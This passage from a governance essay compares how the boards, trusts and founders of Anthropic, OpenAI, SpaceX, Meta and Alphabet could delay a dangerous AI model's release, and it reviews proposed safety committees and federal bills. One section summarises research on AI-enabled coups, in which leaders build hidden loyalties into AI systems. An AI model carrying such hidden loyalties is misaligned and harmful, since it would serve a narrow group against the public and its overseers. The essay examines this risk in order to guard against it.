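The founders made those choices before they had the Class F share, while managing a private company whose investors had accepted its mission. The choices are good evidence that the founders will sometimes give up revenue, but weaker evidence that they needed half the votes to do it. Public investors may well be less patient, but without the founders' share they would have elected only three of the seven directors, and the trust's majority could have resisted them.

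Anthropic also warns that its structure could make an unwanted merger or takeover harder. The trust already provided much of that protection, since a buyer of ordinary shares could not replace the trust's four directors. But under the older override, a buyer with enough votes might have abolished the trust. Moving that power to the founders and employees removes this risk, which is probably the best argument for the new terms. However, the company could also have removed it by requiring the trustees to consent to any change.

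Long before the listing, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that shareholders could apparently overrule or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had never shown the trust could do anything shareholders disliked. The trust has since obtained its majority and Anthropic has published much more about its terms, so "powerless" is too strong. The objection about shareholders now applies to the founders and employees. The trust has used its power to appoint directors, but a serious disagreement with Amodei would be a much harder test.

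Other critics think the structure has not kept Anthropic to its promises. On November 18, 2026, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a statement calling Anthropic unsafe, Mint reported. Its supporters include Oliver Hart, who won the Nobel Prize in economics. One complaint is that in February Anthropic dropped a commitment to pause development on its own if its safety measures were inadequate. The trust's directors became a majority only in April, so they could not have blocked that change by themselves. They could have pressed to reverse it afterwards, but may have agreed with management that a pause would achieve little if rivals carried on.

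### One founder or seven

At SpaceX, Musk alone can choose most of the directors and block his own dismissal. Amodei needs the votes of three other co-founders to direct the Class F share, and the share fills only three board seats. Four of the other six co-founders could elect someone else in his place.

Each of Anthropic's seven founders owns less than 2 percent of the company, so Bebchuk and Kastiel's warning about controllers with small stakes applies to them in principle. But self-dealing would be harder for Amodei than for a sole controller, because a deal that enriched him alone would cost the other six founders money, and he would need at least three of them to support it in a shareholder vote.

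Shared control is a weaker check on beliefs that the founders have in common. They left OpenAI together and have stayed united for more than five years, and several have known each other for over a decade. If all seven are wrong about a risk, the six votes besides Amodei's will not correct the mistake. The founders are also not equals at work. Of the other six, five hold senior posts under Amodei, including those of chief science officer and chief compute officer, and one is his sister. A founder who resigns or is dismissed for cause can lose their vote in Founder LLC, so a founder who opposes the chief executive could lose both their job and their say over the company.

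Control by seven people can also outlast control by one. Five founders would have to leave without eligible successors before the Class F share began to lapse. As members leave, fewer people are needed for the majority that directs the share, three when five members remain and two when three remain. If Dario and Daniela Amodei were among the last three, the siblings could direct 50.1 percent of the general vote, except on decisions that require a larger majority.

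If the six founders who make up Founder LLC stayed split three to three, the LLC would generally have to follow the Class A vote. The founders own about a fifth of the Class A shares, so the public investors could then decide who filled the three seats.

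## How could the board of an AI developer overrule its chief executive?

Suppose a safety team finds that a new AI model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. Customers are eager for the model, and the chief executive, who thinks the team is exaggerating, wants to release it on Monday.

The directors could lawfully order a delay, even at a company with no special mission. Weiss notes in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* that directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation can usually defend such caution as good for the company's long-term value, and that courts rarely second-guess them.

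But the directors first have to hear about the danger. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, requires large AI developers to give safety staff an anonymous way to report catastrophic risks internally. The developer must share these reports with its directors at least once a quarter. The law probably covers all five companies in the table, and their own policies may require earlier warnings. With only the quarterly reports, the directors might not learn of the danger until almost three months after the release.

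| Company | Who must be told | Who can stop the release | Who can replace those people, and how fast | What staff and investors can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | An internal advisory group and Sam Altman or his delegate. What the Foundation's safety committee must be told is not public | Altman, the committee, or a majority of the company's directors | The Foundation can replace the company's directors at any time. The Foundation's own directors choose one another | Staff can threaten to leave. Investors can remove a few directors but not choose their successors |
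| Anthropic | At least the directors, quarterly. What the trustees must be told is unclear | Dario Amodei, or a majority of the directors | The trust can replace four directors and the founders three. Any notice period is unclear | Founders and employees together can overrule the trust, by an unclear majority. Outside investors cannot |
| SpaceX | At least the directors, quarterly | Elon Musk, or a majority of the directors | Musk can replace most of the directors at any time | Staff can threaten to leave. Investors can sell or refuse new money |
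| Meta | At least the directors, quarterly | Mark Zuckerberg, or a majority of the directors | Zuckerberg, at the next annual election at the latest | Staff can threaten to leave. Investors can sell |
| Alphabet | At least the directors, quarterly | Sundar Pichai, or a majority of the directors | Larry Page and Sergey Brin together, at the next annual election at the latest | Staff can threaten to leave. Investors could decide an election if the founders disagreed |

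OpenAI's safety committee can halt a release without first replacing anyone. The company's charter protects its directors from liability when they put safety ahead of profit. Fried and Reiter found that holders of two-thirds of the votes outside the Foundation can remove up to a third of the company's directors in any 12 months.

Anthropic's trustees have no such veto. If the directors refused to stop the model, the trustees would have to find new directors who agreed with them, and they might not manage that before Monday. According to Fried and Reiter, some board decisions before the listing also needed the support of either 61 percent of the directors or one director elected by investors. The trust's four directors make up only 57 percent of the board. The requirement probably ended when the investors' preferred shares disappeared at the listing.

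After a vote for delay, Musk could remove the directors his Class B shares elect and appoint others the same day, but Pichai could not.

Speed matters because a company cannot recall a model once people have downloaded its files. It can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but users may already have done harm with it.

### Will directors give in to money?

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, an unsigned 2025 article in the Harvard Law Review, doubts that legal powers like these will protect a company's mission. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who coined the phrase "amoral drift", imagine a buyer who offers a high price for a responsible company and plans to make it more profitable but more harmful. Each small shareholder knows that one vote won't decide the outcome, so even those who dislike the plan may sell. Directors who want to keep control may then adopt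 the harmful strategy themselves.

OpenAI and Anthropic designed their structures mainly to resist pressure from investors. The article argues that this left them exposed to "superstakeholders", meaning employees and suppliers who own valuable stakes in the company and are hard to replace. Employees who earn only a salary have reason to prefer a stable company, because they could lose their jobs if a gamble fails. Owning valuable shares gives them a reason to gamble, and skilled AI researchers can easily find other work if the gamble fails. Microsoft was also a superstakeholder. Altman once told an interviewer that losing access to Microsoft's servers would effectively paralyse OpenAI's work.

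The article relies mainly on Altman's return in 2023 and describes its account of the board's thinking as speculative. Money may not have been the employees' main motive. Delaying one model would also threaten their wealth much less than dismissing the chief executive in the middle of a share sale. At Anthropic, many employees have pledged stock to charity, which reduces what they personally stand to gain.

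Weiss shows how financial pressure could sway even directors who care only about society. Suppose a model has a net value to society of V, and an extra safety feature would add 10. An investor threatens to stop funding the company unless it releases the model immediately without the feature. If the directors refuse, the company closes and the model is worth nothing.

Without the threat, the directors would add the feature and release the model if V + 10 were above zero. Under the threat, they release the unimproved model if V is above zero and otherwise let the company close. The threat therefore costs society

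max(0, V + 10) − max(0, V).

If V is 5, the public gets a model worth 5 instead of 15, a loss of 10. If V is −5, the directors refuse to release a harmful model, and the public loses the improved version, which would have been worth 5. If V is −15, even the improved model would do more harm than good, so the threat changes nothing.

Directors who yield in the first case are choosing the better of two bad options. But the investor would also lose money if the company closed, so the threat may be a bluff. Investors might never threaten directors who were known for refusing. The threat would also have little effect at Meta or Alphabet, which can pay for their own research, or at Anthropic while it still has most of the money from its listing.

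*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* suggests changing the incentives for employees and suppliers. A company could give employees more shares if it met safety targets over three years. But someone would have to measure safety, and a researcher's work might cause harm long after the three years ended.

The company could also borrow cheaply from investors who share its mission, and use the cash to pay people who would otherwise want shares. The debt would turn into shares if the company abandoned the mission. If the company had 900 shares and the debt became 100 new ones, every existing owner's stake would shrink by a tenth. Few investors may want to lend on these terms, according to the article. The company would also need a credible way to decide when it had abandoned its mission.

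### The Ben & Jerry's case

Fried and Reiter agree that mission-minded directors may do too little, but warn that they may also do too much. They call such directors "self-appointed mission guardians" when they choose their own successors and can override investors. They know of only three companies that have combined such guardians with profit-seeking investors whose interests sharply conflict with the mission: OpenAI, Anthropic and the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's.

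Unilever, a consumer goods company, bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000. To secure the deal, it agreed to appoint only two of the 11 directors on Ben & Jerry's board. The other nine would choose their own successors. The board was responsible for Ben & Jerry's social mission and the integrity of its brand, while Unilever controlled the subsidiary's finances and operations and appointed its chief executive.

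For two decades the two sides mostly kept their disputes private. The directors said their objections persuaded Unilever in 2008 not to close a factory in Vermont. In July 2021, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew the licence of Avi Zinger, who made and sold its ice cream in Israel. The directors objected to sales in Israeli-controlled territory beyond the country's 1967 borders. But Israeli law did not allow Zinger to refuse customers in that territory while serving the rest of the country, so in practice ending those sales meant leaving Israel altogether.

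Unilever had opposed the decision but suffered much of the backlash. At least six US states told their pension funds to sell Unilever securities, and New York's fund alone held $111 million of the company's shares. Zinger sued. Unilever quickly lost almost $10 billion in market value, though it also published disappointing financial results around that time.

In June 2022, Unilever settled with Zinger by giving him the Israeli business, including the rights to the brand's Hebrew name. He could now sell the ice cream there indefinitely, the opposite of what the directors wanted. They sued Unilever, settled, and sued again in 2024.

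Unilever moved its ice cream brands into a separate company, Magnum, in December 2025. Magnum limited directors to nine years of service, which forced out the chair, Anuradha Mittal, and two others. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct. Early in 2026, the former directors asked a court to let them challenge these changes.

Fried and Reiter call the outcome "double trouble" because the directors harmed both investors and their own cause. They see the same pattern in the OpenAI board's dismissal of Altman.

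### Can three companies support a rule?

Fried and Reiter rest their warning mainly on Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI, because Anthropic has not had a comparable crisis and its investors could originally overrule the trust. Both boards failed, but two cases are weak evidence of how often such boards fail. Even if only 22 percent of them ended in disaster, two chosen at random would both fail about one time in 20 (0.22 × 0.22 ≈ 0.05). The Ben & Jerry's board had also worked for 21 years before its crisis.

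The two boards failed for different reasons. Unilever could give the Israeli business to Zinger because the Ben & Jerry's directors had only limited powers. OpenAI's directors had full legal control but could not keep their staff. It is also unclear how much concern about safety led them to dismiss Altman, and OpenAI's investors have since done very well. The paper discloses that Fried was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes it covers.

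Self-appointed controllers have a better record at some other companies. A charitable trust controls the chocolate maker Hershey, and a foundation controls the drug company Novo Nordisk. Fried and Reiter consider these cases different because the trust and the foundation need the companies' profits to fund their charitable work. An AI developer's mission may require it to give up profits. The distinction is reasonable, but it leaves very few companies to generalize from.

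Fried and Reiter doubt that OpenAI's present directors will provoke another crisis soon. The company presumably chose them partly because they would behave differently from their predecessors. The directors also know that if they cancelled a project, engineers could take it elsewhere and rivals might release something similar. Fried and Reiter worry more about the distant future, since nobody knows who will be on the board then or what they will care about.

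The case for mission-minded directors is stronger when they can use milder powers before dismissing a chief executive, such as delaying a model for more tests. Without such powers, a board can only accept a decision or start a crisis, so it may do too little for years and then overreact. OpenAI's safety committee has twice formally requested delays, and neither request caused a revolt.

Fried and Reiter also see a benefit in letting a large majority of investors remove guardians who behave unreasonably. They expect investors to hold back if humanity is really in danger. At Anthropic, the founders and employees now hold this power instead. If the trust tried to stop the release of the dangerous model, the people able to overrule it would include the chief executive, his co-founders and staff whose shares might rise in value if it were released.

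### Who judges the danger better?

Directors without a financial stake may still make bad decisions. Weiss distinguishes between harm caused by conflicts of interest and harm caused by incompetence. Outsiders have fewer conflicts, but founders usually understand the technology better, especially when it is new. Outsiders who distrust a founder's motives may block a product that the founder correctly tells them is safe.

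Who can best judge an AI product's risks depends on the product. Anyone can see how terrible a malfunction would be in a system that controls nuclear missiles, but only a technical expert can estimate how likely it is. A program that recommends music may be easy to understand, but its effect on culture is hard to predict, so outside directors with public policy experience have more to offer there.

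A board can sometimes be the safer choice even if it judges models less accurately than the founder. Suppose that ten of every 100 new models are dangerous. The founder recognises nine of these but releases four of the nine anyway for the money, so five dangerous models reach the public. Outside directors recognise only seven but stop them all, so three reach the public. The directors also block eight safe models by mistake, while the founder blocks none. Giving the directors the decision therefore prevents two dangerous releases and eight safe ones, which is worthwhile if a dangerous release does more than four times as much harm as a safe one does good.

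The harm from a model that could help someone make a biological weapon could easily be that large. Outside directors can also question the safety team directly, rather than relying only on their own judgement or the founder's. The team knows the technology well and may have less to gain from the release than the founder does, so its answers could close much of the gap in knowledge between the directors and the founder.

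Weiss calls the idea of building a public mission into a startup's structure "very fragile". He thinks it can work when, for example, the company does not depend heavily on one investor or supplier and has unusually capable outside directors. But unusual structures can make capital and staff more expensive, which could delay useful products. Investors were eager to deal with the famous founders of OpenAI and Anthropic, but an ordinary startup would have less room to bargain.

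### A safety committee required by law

In *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, Fan and Nguyen (2025) propose making safety a duty of the board at every AI startup. They want states to amend company law to require a safety committee of three independent directors, all experts in AI safety. The committee would keep up with the technology's risks, recommend safety rules to the full board and require regular audits. They cite the departures of safety researchers from OpenAI as evidence that existing structures do not work. Those who left include Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led a team that studied how to control very capable AI.

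In the example, the committee would give the safety team an obvious place to take its report, but Fan and Nguyen do not say that the committee could block a release. If the full board sided with the chief executive, the committee's members could only object or resign. Nothing in the proposal stops a founder from choosing those members or voting them out, which is the usual weakness of independent directors.

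Fan and Nguyen compare the committee to the audit, pay and nominating committees of listed companies. The stock exchanges set the requirements for those committees. Fan and Nguyen attribute them to the SEC, but the rule they cite mainly concerns disclosure. If a safety rule included the exchanges' exemption for controlled companies, SpaceX and Anthropic could avoid it. The audit committee is the best model of the three because the exemption does not cover it.

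If only one state imposed the requirement, a company could easily escape it by reincorporating in another state. Tesla, for example, moved its incorporation from Delaware to Texas. A federal law or a rule that both large stock exchanges adopted would be harder to avoid. Finding members could also be difficult, because many of the best-qualified people work for AI developers, hope to work for them or own shares in them.

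### Is founder control a shield or a danger?

Hart and Zingales list dual-class shares among the ways a founder could keep a company responsible after it goes public, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*. Anthropic defends its founders' votes on similar grounds. A founder with most of the votes could hold back a dangerous model even if other shareholders complained, but those votes would also protect a founder who wanted to release it.

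The stakes are unusually high when one person controls a very capable AI system. *Investor Brief* (2026), by the investor advocacy group Open MIC, warns against leaving the technology to a few "founder kings". It urges investors to demand better terms before AI companies go public, when investors have the most leverage. The brief goes too far in describing insider control as "without any oversight", since regulators and courts can still act. It also attributes persistent financial underperformance to multi-class shares, although studies of these companies have found mixed results.

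A more serious version of the argument concerns political power. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought point out that people who seize power have always needed the cooperation of many others, such as soldiers and officials, who can refuse illegal orders. If AI could do their work, a small group might no longer need them. The researchers fear that leaders could make AI systems loyal to themselves, build hidden loyalties into them, or keep the most capable models for their own use.

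OpenAI's employees were able to bring Sam Altman back after the board fired him in 2023 because the company could not operate without them. If AI did most of the research, a chief executive could keep the company running even if the staff resigned. Employees would then lose much of their power to resist a founder's misuse of the technology or to protect a founder from the board.

This is a reason to divide control even when a company's founder is careful. Several people would have to approve the most dangerous uses of a model, and an outside auditor could check the model for hidden loyalties. Sharing control would sometimes slow a good decision. But a founder who sincerely wants to protect safety from investor pressure could let an independent committee stop a release and still keep enough votes to resist a takeover.

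### Making it easier for directors to say no

A safety committee's members can resist the chief executive more easily if they cannot lose their seats for doing so. A company could give them fixed terms of several years and allow removal only for serious misconduct. If they could not serve a second term, they would also have no reason to please the person who controlled reappointment. In Delaware, the company would normally need a staggered board to limit removal this way.

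These protections must be hard to change. Magnum pushed Mittal off the Ben & Jerry's board, at least for now, by amending the company's bylaws. A founder with most of the votes would have to give up the power to amend the protected terms single-handedly. Companies also need some way to remove a director who is incapable or has lost interest, since protected terms help bad directors too.

Very short terms have a different drawback, because directors may not serve long enough to feel like owners. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* cites research suggesting that foundation-owned companies do better when the foundation's directors feel this way. It expresses doubt that Anthropic's trustees would come to feel like owners on one-year terms.

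Independent directors also need information that does not pass through the chief executive. A safety committee could have its own budget, a small technical staff, and the right to see test results and question employees in private. The head of the safety team could report to the committee as well as to management, and dismissing that person could require the committee's approval. Outsiders would still struggle to judge how well these arrangements worked. Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that "it's really hard to know how well a company is governed" because companies have to disclose so little.

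Whistleblower channels help when this reporting fails. California's law bars developers from punishing safety staff who report a catastrophic danger, and requires developers to give monthly updates to anyone who uses the anonymous channel. If a report accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company does not have to share it with that person. But the law does not require directors to respond, and the quarterly reports they receive are too slow when a release is imminent. A company could send urgent warnings to the committee within a day.

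If the committee can only object to a release, the model goes out unless its members learn of the danger and act in time. Requiring their approval keeps the model unreleased until they vote, so withholding information no longer helps the chief executive. This would be too slow for every minor update, but a company could require approval for models that reach a set level of danger in testing.

### Regulators outside the company

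A founder-controlled company has little reason to adopt these protections voluntarily. Fried and Reiter warn regulators not to rely on companies to install powerful guardians. They add that one cautious company may achieve little if its rivals take the business it gives up. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* concludes that people who consider AI a serious threat should not leave the problem to private companies.

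By December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate the most capable AI systems, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). None had become law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, while leaving stronger state laws in place.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would affect the example most clearly, because the company would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would also let the government block the model but sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they might see the safety team's report at the same time as the chief executive. The draft would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions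 that harm outsiders, which would give investors a financial reason to care about these risks.

A regulator with the power to block a model could use it no matter who elected the developer's directors. Musk, who could replace most of SpaceX's board in a day, could not replace the officials reviewing its model. The regulator could also apply the same rule to every US developer, which would reduce the fear that a cautious company would lose business to a reckless one.

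Regulators have weaknesses too. They need technical experts, who are scarce, and a company may know much more about its model than they do. Fried and Reiter doubt that the attorneys general who supervise OpenAI have the will, the means or the political influence to protect the public effectively, and a federal agency could have the same problem. Government control could also concentrate power, and officials could misuse their access to advanced models, so courts and Congress would have to supervise the regulator.

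None of these measures could help soon. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, so even if Congress passed the draft immediately, those provisions would not apply until the middle of 2028.
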